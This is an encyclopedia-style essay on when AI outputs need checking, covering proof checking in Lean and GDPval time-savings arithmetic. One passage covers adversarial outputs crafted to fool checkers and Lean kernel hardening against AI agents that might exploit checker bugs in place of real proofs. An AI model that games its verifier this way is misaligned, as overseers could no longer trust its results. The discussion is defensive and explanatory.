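# The verification problem in using AI outputs for analysis: when a checker is needed and when the model adds nothing

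## The dilemma and what its premises claim

The verification problem in using artificial intelligence is the question of when a person may rely on a model's work without checking it, and whether the model contributes anything if the work must be checked. It arises mainly with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write fluently about almost any subject, including when they are wrong, so their mistakes read as smoothly as everything else. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) observes that vendors market LLMs as a way to save time and effort, but with the caveat that users should verify the output. Many people have noticed that this checking could use up the time and effort saved.

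An output is anything the model produces, such as a figure, a claim, an argument, a classification or a whole report. Analysis means drawing a conclusion from evidence, as opposed to retrieving or formatting that evidence. The argument that AI analysis is useless either way runs as follows.

1. The user either can or cannot verify an output.
2. If the user cannot verify it, the user should not rely on it.
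3. If the user can verify it, the user could have produced it at about the same cost.
4. Therefore the model adds nothing.

Premise 2 is the first horn of the dilemma and premise 3 is the second.

### Who argues it and who rejects it

The blog post *Jeopardy! world* (hauleth, 2025) states both horns of the dilemma: people who know a subject don't need to ask the model, and people who don't know it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Hauleth asked ChatGPT whether six-character codes, made of digits and capital letters without the easily confused 0, O, 1, I and L, would be enough to number ten million records at random. Those 31 symbols give about 888 million codes, so ChatGPT said yes. The arithmetic was right, but the answer didn't account for the codes being assigned at random. Because the number of pairs that could match grows much faster than the number of records (the birthday problem),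 random codes have a 50% chance of a duplicate after about 35,000 records and a 99% chance after about 90,000. A reader who didn't know the birthday problem would have seen a correct calculation and accepted the answer.

In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans reached the second horn of the dilemma by checking a table of smartphone market shares made by OpenAI's research tool. The table gave Apple's iOS a 69% share, but one of its two sources did not contain that figure, and the other led back to a research firm whose numbers were nearly the reverse: 63% for Android and 36% for iOS. Evans wrote that if he had to check every number, he might as well make the table himself. Lawyers know a version of this problem as the verification-value paradox, after the paper of that name by Yuvaraj (2025).

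The best case for premise 3 comes from researchers who hand whole projects to AI agents. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that a person who writes code comes to understand it along the way, while a person who checks someone else's code must rebuild that understanding afterwards. Rebuilding it takes more work when the reasoning is deeper, since a checker who skips a level can miss errors that compound. If that is right, checking a long analysis could be nearly as much work as doing it.

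Plenty of testimony supports the first horn. Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming contests, said they could not reliably judge AI output in fields they did not fully understand. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, argued in *On Working with Wizards* (2025) that users are turning from partners into an audience, because newer systems produce elaborate work from a vague request without the user's involvement.

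Some people accept one horn and reject the other. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned students who learn from ChatGPT that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". Yet *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, his December 2022 essay with Sayash Kapoor, lists tasks for which the chatbot is still extremely useful, beginning with those where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging. Hauleth makes a slightly weaker concession, that AI is most useful where people can quickly review a result and throw it away.

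Others reject the argument outright. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a legal practitioner's reply to Yuvaraj, says that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports as part of competent practice. The reply has a point, because if premise 3 held for everything a senior lawyer can check, law firms would have no reason to employ juniors. The blogger simianwords, in *The generation vs verification delta explains why LLM's are useful*, calls the argument lazy and offers a small counterexample. The blogger could not recall a word, described it to ChatGPT and got back "confers", which took no effort to recognise.

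### One brief, ten outputs

Suppose an investor asks a model for a one-page brief on three listed companies. The brief gives each company's revenue, operating cash flow and long-term debt, nine figures in all, and cites the latest annual filings as the source. It ends with a judgement on which company is soundest.

The nine figures fall under premise 3. Anyone who can open a filing can find the long-term debt and compare it with the figure given, so the question is whether checking the figures takes as much work as compiling them would have. The closing judgement about which company is soundest is different because it can't be looked up in a filing. An investor with no training in credit analysis has nothing to compare the judgement with, so premise 2 applies. A credit analyst could test it by reading the filings and forming a view, which is close to the situation in premise 3.

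Premise 1 therefore has no single answer for the page as a whole. The parts are also not fully independent. One wrong debt figure can overturn the judgement, but nine correct figures do not establish it, because the company with the least debt may have to repay all of it next month, which none of the nine would show.

A checker is any person or procedure that tests whether an output is correct, such as the investor or a script that compares the brief with a database of filings. Checkers work best where there is a ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the model, such as the debt figure printed in the filing. That independence is easy to lose. *In Large Language Models We Trust*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that a web search may show the user an AI summary with errors of its own.

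Even careful testers can get the ground truth wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four families of models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance and found a mistake in the answer key. The key treated a client as meeting the legal size thresholds when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and another looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. Ahuja's automatic checks all passed, and the error came to light only because a result looked implausible. He could then re-derive the keys that rested on arithmetic, but he had no independent way to check those that rested on legal judgement, and the same is true of answers to the investor's question about soundness.

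### Four meanings of "verify"

The simplest way to verify an output is to recompute it. The investor pulls the nine figures from the three filings without looking at the brief, then compares them with the brief's. This takes as much work as producing the figures would have, so if "verify" means recomputing, premise 3 is true almost by definition.

It often takes less work to test a property that a correct answer must have. Hamel Husain, in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, lists the tests a data scientist uses on a number: compare it with a source that colleagues already trust, clarify the definition (net revenue may or may not include returns and discounts), look at a related quantity that should move with it, and break the total into its parts. An investor could similarly ask whether a company's reported revenue is plausible given the number of units it sold. These tests catch some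 errors and miss others. Revenue from the wrong year would probably look plausible, and hauleth's answer about the codes would pass any test of its multiplication.

A user can also check an output against the sources it cites. If the brief gives a page number beside each figure, the investor can turn to nine pages instead of searching three filings. Evans distinguishes between whether the sources say what the model reports and whether the sources are right. Opening the cited page answers only the first question. The user still has to open the page, because a model can get a citation wrong in the same way it can get an answer wrong. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* warns that links may be dead or lead to unrelated material.

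*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses that when a model argues for its answer, its explanation need not describe how it reached that answer. The user can still test the explanation's claims by questioning a premise, proposing a counterexample or asking for a test that a computer can run. For the closing judgement, the investor might ask which figure the ranking depends on most and what would reverse the ranking.

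Finally, a user may rely on the source's record without examining the particular output, as people do with thermometers and accountants. The relevant figure is the error rate, the share of a model's outputs of a given kind that are wrong before any check. This rate can vary widely with the kind of task. In Ahuja's tests, the models made no errors when they copied defined fields out of fund documents, though he had generated those documents by script and they were cleaner than real ones. When the models had to reconcile a closing balance with a list of transactions, about a fifth of their answers were wrong. One model got 93% of all its answers right but only 32% of its reconciliations.

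Professional rules already recognise this kind of verification. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 permits lawyers to verify less when prior testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. It adds that a lawyer who cannot run such a test has no basis for verifying less, and that a model's performance can shift even within a named version, so earlier test results can go out of date unnoticed.

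Reading the brief and finding that it sounds sensible is not one of the four. Sutter, in *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output*, asks how an expert can tell "I verified this" apart from "I read it, it felt right". Many users seem to rely on the feeling. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said never. Some of the selective group checked only the answers that struck them as odd, which misses every error that looks normal. An escaped error is one that remains after checking, in the version that someone goes on to use. The University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) recalls that Deloitte had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government over a report whose mistakes allegedly came from AI.

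Separating the four meanings of "verify" makes the argument look weaker. Premise 1 is a truth of logic only if the word keeps one meaning throughout, but the two horns seem plausible under different meanings. If "verify" means recomputing, premise 3 is safe, but under premise 2 nobody may rely on a figure they have not worked out themselves, which would rule out relying on bank statements and blood tests. If it covers all four meanings, premise 2 is hard to dispute, because there is no reason to trust an output with no test, support or record behind it. But premise 3 is then true only if turning to a cited page takes about as much work as searching the filing. A defender might be able to make one of these versions work, but would need evidence about effort and error rates, which the argument alone does not supply.

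### Three meanings of "adds nothing"

Evans complained that checking every number took as long as making the table. Premise 3 is likewise about labour, so it can establish at most that the model saves no work.

A model that saves no work may still supply information. Suppose the brief mentions a lawsuit from a footnote the investor would never have read. Confirming it might take an hour, more than the investor had planned to spend on that company, but the investor would then know something new. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* starts from the observation that LLMs increasingly give people arguments they could not have produced themselves. For such arguments, "could have produced it" in premise 3 is false, however much work they take to check.

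The most demanding meaning concerns the decision. If the investor would have bought the same company whatever the brief said, the brief was worthless to that decision, however accurate or quick to check it was. A brief can add value in this sense but not in the other two, or the reverse. For example, it might save a whole afternoon without changing the decision, or it might take up an afternoon but prevent a bad purchase.

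Premise 2, that the user should not rely on an unverified output, doesn't imply the conclusion by itself either. A person can follow up a tip without relying on it.

### Meno's paradox

The dilemma resembles one in Plato's *Meno*, written around 385 BCE. After he and Socrates fail to define virtue, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he does not know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. In the text that Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3* reprints, Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody can inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they do not know, because they don't know what to look for. Replacing "know" with "verify" turns these two halves into the two horns of the verification dilemma.

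The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* sets out the usual reply, that the dilemma assumes people have either complete knowledge or none. Most inquiry starts in between, where someone can recognise an answer without already having it. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) discusses an influential reading by Gail Fine and Terence Irwin, on which an inquirer needs only a description that identifies what they are looking for, and true beliefs are enough to provide one.

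Socrates demonstrates with an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet, and so an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, then sees that this gives an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, gets nine, and rejects that too. He still doesn't know the answer, but he can reject wrong ones because he knows the area must be eight. Socrates then draws a square on the diagonal of the first. The boy counts the half-squares inside it, finds that they add up to eight square feet, and accepts the answer. Socrates supplied the answer and the boy checked it by his own reckoning, which is roughly what defenders of AI analysis say a user can do.

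Michael Polanyi revived the paradox in the twentieth century, arguing that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem left to solve. Michael Bradie, in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974), answered that this is easy to refute. Herbert Simon, in *Discussion* (1977), agreed that the premise is generally false and set out conditions under which it fails.

The reply to Meno doesn't settle the modern argument, because premise 3 includes a clause that Meno never used, "at about the same cost". The reply shows that someone can recognise an answer without already having it, but not that recognising it takes little effort. The boy could test each guess in a moment because he had an exact target of eight square feet, whereas an investor who asks which company is soundest has no such target.

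### What would test each premise

Premise 3 depends on how much time and effort checking takes. The open questions are whether checking an answer is generally easier than finding it, whether an output still saves time when someone reviews it in full, and how much checking is worth doing. Another is how the premise applies to arguments that a person can check but could not have produced.

Premise 2 raises statistical questions: how much evidence an unchecked output provides, whether checking a sample can justify using the whole set, and when a second check is independent of the first.

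Premise 1 assumes that users can tell whether they can verify something. Experiments on how well people catch errors in AI output bear directly on this assumption. So does scalable oversight, the field that studies how a weaker overseer can judge the work of a more capable system, for example by having two AI systems debate or one criticise the other. If such methods work, they move outputs from premise 1's "cannot verify" category to its "can verify" category. The hardest cases for the premise are those like the investor's closing judgement, where competent people share no test of correctness. Some argue that in such cases no output a human could check would be powerful enough to matter.

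## Is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Premise 3 is that anyone who can verify an output could have produced it with about the same effort. Theoretical computer science has a precise counterpart to this claim, which most people in the field expect to be false.

### P, NP and the number 8,633

The obvious way to split 8,633 into two smaller factors is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime until one goes in exactly. The first that does is 89, the 24th prime, so this method takes 24 divisions. Someone who already has the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

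Longer numbers widen the gap. Finding the two six-digit prime factors of a twelve-digit number by trial division can take up to 78,498 divisions, but checking them by multiplying on paper takes only 36 single-digit products, compared with four for 89 × 97. Faster methods exist, but they also become impractical once the numbers are long enough. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the consultant John Cook gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking them against their product takes a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible, a difference that internet security depends on.

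Computer scientists describe such gaps with two classes of yes-or-no problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a number has a factor below a given limit is a problem in NP. The certificate is the factor itself, such as 89 for the number 8,633 and a limit of 90.

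Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The conjecture P ≠ NP is that, for some problems in NP, a computer can check a certificate in polynomial time but cannot find the answer in polynomial time. If the conjecture is true, premise 3 is false as a general claim about computation.

The conjecture concerns only some problems in NP, though, and a proof of it would not even show that factoring is hard. It describes how the work grows as inputs get longer, so it has no bearing on whether nine particular figures take longer to find than to check. It also assumes that the checker receives a certificate. Anyone can multiply two primes, but a person who receives only the product would normally have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Similarly, an investor has something like a certificate only when the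 figures come with page numbers.

Many problems besides factoring have certificates. A student who guesses the solution to a differential equation can check it by substituting it into the equation. Cook adds that some optimisation problems yield a certificate that the solution is the best possible one, so a phone can verify what a powerful computer found. Randomised checks and interactive proofs, in which the checker can ask questions, let a weak checker verify even more.

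### When a check is cheap and when it is dear

Outside mathematics, the effort needed to check an answer varies far more. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, collects examples at both extremes. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its 27 rows, columns and boxes. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works.

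Premise 3 is right about other tasks, where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means adding them again. Following someone else's data-processing script closely enough to know that it works can take as long as writing one. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* makes the same complaint about code in general.

Checking an answer can also take longer than proposing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Wei also gives the hypothetical example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to suggest but would take years to test on a general population.

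This last group is consistent with the point that a checker can always ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch, because suggesting a diet doesn't solve the problem of finding a healthy one. Anyone who wants good reason to believe in a diet has to run the trial, whoever suggested it. The model therefore saves only the moment it took to suggest the diet, and the conclusion that it adds almost no labour is correct here. With an essay, a fluent draft can leave its user with more work than a blank page, because they have to trace every claim to its source. If they had written the essay from sources they had read, they would already know where each claim came from.

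The investor's brief contains something from each group. The nine figures are quick to check if they come with page numbers. Without page numbers, checking them takes about as much work as compiling them. The judgement about which company is soundest is closer to the diet, because the best evidence for it is what happens to the three companies over the following years.

People can move a task from one group to another by preparing the check in advance. Wei mentions answer keys for competition mathematics and test cases for programming problems, where a website can run a submitted program on many inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The difference between the two matters for premise 3. Someone with an answer key already has the answer and doesn't need a model for that question, so the key is useful mainly for finding out how good the model is. But someone can write fifty test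 cases without knowing how to write a program that passes them all, so here the model supplies something the checker lacked. The program may still fail on inputs that nobody thought to test.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, because training needs a quick and reliable signal of success. As evidence, he notes that most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, were easy to score and have since been solved. But he also says that a benchmark that was hard to score would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. If the law is even roughly right, models will tend to be most dependable where users can check them most easily, and least dependable on questions like the investor's last one.

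### Programs that halt and piles of sand

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, disputed the general claim that verifying is easier than generating, using the halting problem as a counterexample. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

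Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied with the example of a pile of sand. A worker asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one that is twelve inches tall. If the worker instead delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it would take very precise instruments and some agreement about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that might not, such as one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one.

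Wentworth thought this missed the difficulty. A checker has to work on any output it receives, and an adversary may look for outputs that fool both the checking tool and its user. Nobody would send such an output back, because it would not seem doubtful. He also suspected that everyday experience misleads people, since they mostly delegate work that is easy to check.

Christiano granted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that once someone points out a real security hole in a program, others can usually confirm it easily, and that AI systems could point out such holes. He asked for an example of a hole whose existence was hard to confirm. Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of any is weak evidence that they are rare. He cited the notorious unreliability of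 jury verdicts as indirect evidence that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly exposed a flaw in another's case. A commenter objected that juries might be unreliable for other reasons.

Turing's theorem rules out a method that decides every case, but users of a model don't need one. They can accept only simple outputs that come with reasons, though they will then reject some correct work. So Christiano is right that the halting example leaves plenty of room for delegation. But rejecting doubtful outputs only helps if the bad ones look doubtful, and hauleth's calculation about the six-character codes looked perfectly clear but was wrong, even though nobody was trying to deceive. Still, anyone who knew the birthday problem could have pointed out the error in a sentence, and hauleth could have confirmed it in a minute, which is Christiano's other point.

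### "There is one" and "there are none"

Confirming a flaw is easier than confirming that no flaws remain, and the same difference appears in much of analysis. If a lawyer asks a model to search 40,000 documents for any that bear on a dispute, and the model returns twelve, the lawyer can read those twelve to check whether each is relevant. But confirming directly that the model missed nothing would require reading the other 39,988, which the lawyer used the model to avoid.

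The definition of NP has the same asymmetry, because it requires certificates only for "yes" answers. Cook notes that finding a solution proves that one exists, but someone who has found none may not have looked hard enough. Sometimes there is still a short proof that no solution exists. For example, no numbers x and y can satisfy x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 4, because the first two conditions give x + y ≥ 5. Such proofs depend on a structure that covers every case at once, and a collection of 40,000 emails has no such structure.

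Many analytical conclusions are implicitly claims of absence. "The leading case on this point" means that no later case overrules it, and "the main cause" means that no other cause matters more. The investor's closing judgement that one company is the soundest likewise means that nothing in the three filings, or outside them, would reverse the ranking. Premise 3 is often close to the truth for such claims, since a full check repeats the whole search.

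### Outputs used only as leads

An incomplete and unreliable set of results can still help a user who doesn't need the complete set. The lawyer with no other way to find relevant documents is better off with twelve candidates than with none, as long as nobody treats the twelve as the full list. An output that a person intends to check before using is a lead, so premise 2 doesn't apply to it.

Suppose a lead has probability p of being right and is worth V if it is, and checking it takes effort c, measured in the same units as V. The user spends c either way and gains V only if the lead is right, so the expected gain is pV − c. The lead is therefore worth following when p is greater than c/V.

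Suppose the hour needed to confirm the footnote lawsuit in the investor's brief is worth $100 to the investor, and knowing about a real lawsuit would save $2,000 on average. Checking breaks even when a tip has a 5% chance (100/2,000) of being right, so tips like this would be worth checking even if the model were wrong nine times out of ten. Twenty of them would cost $2,000 to check and save about $4,000. If only 3% were right, they would save about $1,200, and the investor would do better to ignore them. This illustrates Cook's point that an unreliable AI solution is acceptable if verifying it is far easier than generating it.

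The formula holds only if V is the extra value the lead provides, so a lawsuit the investor would have read about anyway is worth nothing as a lead. The check must also be good enough to expose false leads, or the investor will act on some of them. The formula doesn't cover what the model leaves out, because a brief that mentions no lawsuit gives the investor nothing to look up.

Mathematicians used AI for leads of this kind in November 2026. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note saying that several people, with the help of different AI models, had found and reported problems in it.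 Each report pointed to something an expert could check without finishing the draft. If the models had found nothing, the draft would still have been unproven.

### A proof that no reader could check

On the day Vakil posted the draft, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from a known series at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

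Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a readable paper. A written version had passed 250,000 pages, which would take about twenty years of full-time reading at ten minutes a page, and he said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. Lean is a language for writing mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules. This check doesn't require understanding the argument's strategy, so it works the same way regardless of how long the proof is or who wrote it.

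Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the running times. One independent checker, con-leche, accepted the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

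Premise 3 fails completely here. Many people could verify the output, but none of them could have produced it with nearly as little effort. The 17 million lines are a certificate in the sense used to define NP. Alpöge and Claude did the work of producing them in a form that a machine could test, so the people who checked them needed only a few minutes of computing. When a model gives only a conclusion, its user has to do all of that work.

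### What people still have to check

A machine can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement matches what they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its natural numbers, which include zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would do little damage, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the easier theorem.

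In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the check was unusually easy. The formal statement takes two lines, and a number theorist who knows Lean can read it in a minute. The statement was already in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have shaped it to fit the proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Other theorems need far more reading. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, rests on about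 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most exceptional groups.

A passed check also doesn't show that a written argument accompanying the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. ChatGPT found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the argument they had supplied was wrong. They found milder mismatches between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the Lean code that accompanies it. In one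 place the paper gives a stronger estimate than the code proves. They conclude that the code can't show the paper to be right, but they don't say the paper is wrong.

Someone who wants the reasons as well as the result therefore still has more to read. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to need some time to digest Alpöge's proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, but thirteen of its intermediate claims still lack a written proof. Rubinstein also confirmed a version of the Lean proof that Anthropic staff and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines. A mathematician who only wants to use the theorem needs none of this, but an investor who had to defend a purchase to a committee would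 need the reasons.

The checker also has to be sound. Soundness is a bound on the chance that a check accepts a false claim, and for a proof checker that chance should be zero. In July 2026, a programmer published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about what happens when one repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to a missing test in Lean's kernel. A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

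Errors can also enter through the software around the kernel. The security firm Trail of Bits used a fault in how Lean's compiled code handled text to produce a bogus "checked" proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that listing the proof's assumptions exposes the trick, because one of them is that the compiler can be trusted. Sutherland and Rubinstein both listed the assumptions behind the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

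Lean's developers responded by proving things about the checkers. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the checker con-leche comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into a second language whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same ones. The developers did this because they worried that AI agents might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone told it to.

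Experts spent months building and studying these checkers, far more time than any single check saves. But they only have to do this once for each version of a checker, and anyone can then use it to check the proofs they submit, including proofs much too long to read.

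## When a fully reviewed output still saves time

Most outputs can't go through a proof checker, so a person has to review them. Whether the model still saves time depends on how long the task would take without it, how long the draft and the review take, and how often the draft is good enough to use.

### The break-even acceptance rate

Suppose a task takes a person H minutes without a model. With a model, the draft takes M minutes to generate and R minutes to review. The reviewer accepts the draft with probability w, the acceptance rate. If they reject it, they throw it away and do the task from scratch, which takes another H minutes. The average time with the model is then

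M + R + (1 − w)H.

The model saves time if this is less than H, which simplifies to

w > (M + R)/H.

If generating and reviewing a draft takes a quarter of the unaided time, the model saves time only if the reviewer accepts more than one draft in four. The rule for leads also applies here, with H as the value of a good draft and M + R as the time it takes to find out whether a draft is good.

Premise 3 amounts to saying that R is about as large as H. In that case (M + R)/H is about 1 or more, so even a model that never failed would save no time. By the same formula, a model whose drafts are usually bad can waste time even when checking is quick.

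### GDPval's figures

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made this calculation for professional work. OpenAI's benchmark of the same name contains tasks from 44 occupations that involve producing work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals then compared the models' versions with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which.

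Experts reported that the 220 tasks in the published set took them 404 minutes each on average. Graders took 109 minutes to assess a draft, and this time serves as R. GPT-5, a model from 2025, took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and its acceptance rate was 39%. That is above the break-even rate of (4.5 + 109)/404, or 28%, so GPT-5 saved a little time. The average time per task with GPT-5 was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided.

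GPT-4o, an older model, had an acceptance rate of only 12.5%. An expert who tried it first would have needed about an hour longer than one who worked without it, a speedup of 0.87. Reviewing its drafts took about a quarter as long as doing the work, so premise 3 was false here, but the model still saved no labour.

An expert could also ask for a new draft after each rejection. If every draft has the same chance of success, the average time is (M + R)/w, which gives GPT-5 a speedup of 1.39. The break-even rate is still 28%, so retrying increases the speedup for models above that rate and reduces it for those below, such as GPT-4o, whose speedup falls to 0.46. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation understates the speedup, because people write better instructions and review faster as they go. But a first failure may mean that the model can't do the task, in which case the second draft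 will probably fail too.

Acceptance rates have risen a great deal since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports 70.9% for that model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures count ties with the expert as successes. The GDPval paper defines its rate as the share of drafts rated better than the expert's, but OpenAI later listed almost the same figure for GPT-5, 38.8%, as wins and ties combined. The launch page for OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra* reports other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

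The first four speedups below come from Patwardhan and colleagues. The last three use the same formula with the newer acceptance rates, GPT-5's drafting time, and the same 109 minutes of review.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Speedup with one draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32 |
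| A model that never fails | 100% | 3.56 |

### The review ceiling

The last row gives the maximum speedup when an expert reviews every draft. Even with a perfect model, drafting and review take 113.5 minutes, so the speedup can't exceed 404/113.5, or 3.56 times. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, identifies this as a case of Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers. If a machine speeds up only part of a job, the remaining part limits how fast the whole job can go. Even if drafts were instant, the maximum would be 404/109, or 3.7 times. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval left out review when it said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. It compared the model's drafting time with the expert's working time.

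Review time matters more as models improve. At GPT-5.5's acceptance rate, halving review time would raise the speedup from 2.3 to about 3.4, nearly as much as eliminating every failed draft would. For GPT-4o, the same change would only have brought the speedup to about 1.

Slower models also lower the ceiling. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* reports that GPT-5.2 produced its GDPval work over eleven times faster than the experts. That could mean up to 37 minutes per draft, and the ceiling would be about 2.8 for an expert who waited for it. An expert who did something else meanwhile would lose only the review time.

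### What the formula assumes

Assuming that a rejected draft has to be redone from scratch understates how much time the models save. When graders looked again at a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, graders reversed the first verdict and preferred the model's version, and in most of the rest they rated the draft usable but weaker than the expert's. If a user rejected only the bad and catastrophic drafts, GPT-5's acceptance rate would be about 82% and its speedup about 2.2. In a later version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, graders named factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's samples, missing content in 5.4% and broken formatting in 5.1%. An expert can usually repair a broken layout in far less than seven hours. Since the repair time is unknown, Lijo gives only a range for GPT-5's speedup, from 1.12 if every failed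 draft needs a full redo to 3.56 if repairs take no time.

Suppose each of the nine figures in the investor's brief takes ten minutes to find and two minutes to check against a cited page, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All nine would be right in only 63% of briefs. Finding the figures unaided would take the investor 90 minutes. Checking the model's figures would take 18 minutes, and redoing work would add an average of 33 minutes if the investor threw away every brief containing an error, or 4.5 minutes if the investor replaced only the wrong figures.

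Other assumptions favour the models. GDPval's instructions give the model the full context, and the formula leaves out the time it takes to write them. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. Half an hour spent explaining each task would lower the ceiling from 3.56 to 2.8.

The 109 minutes is also the time graders took to compare drafts, which is a different job from approving a report for use. Graders choosing the better of two reports have to read both, but they don't have to check every figure. If approval took twice as long, the break-even rate would be 55%. GPT-5 would then have added time, while GPT-5.5 would still have saved about 30%.

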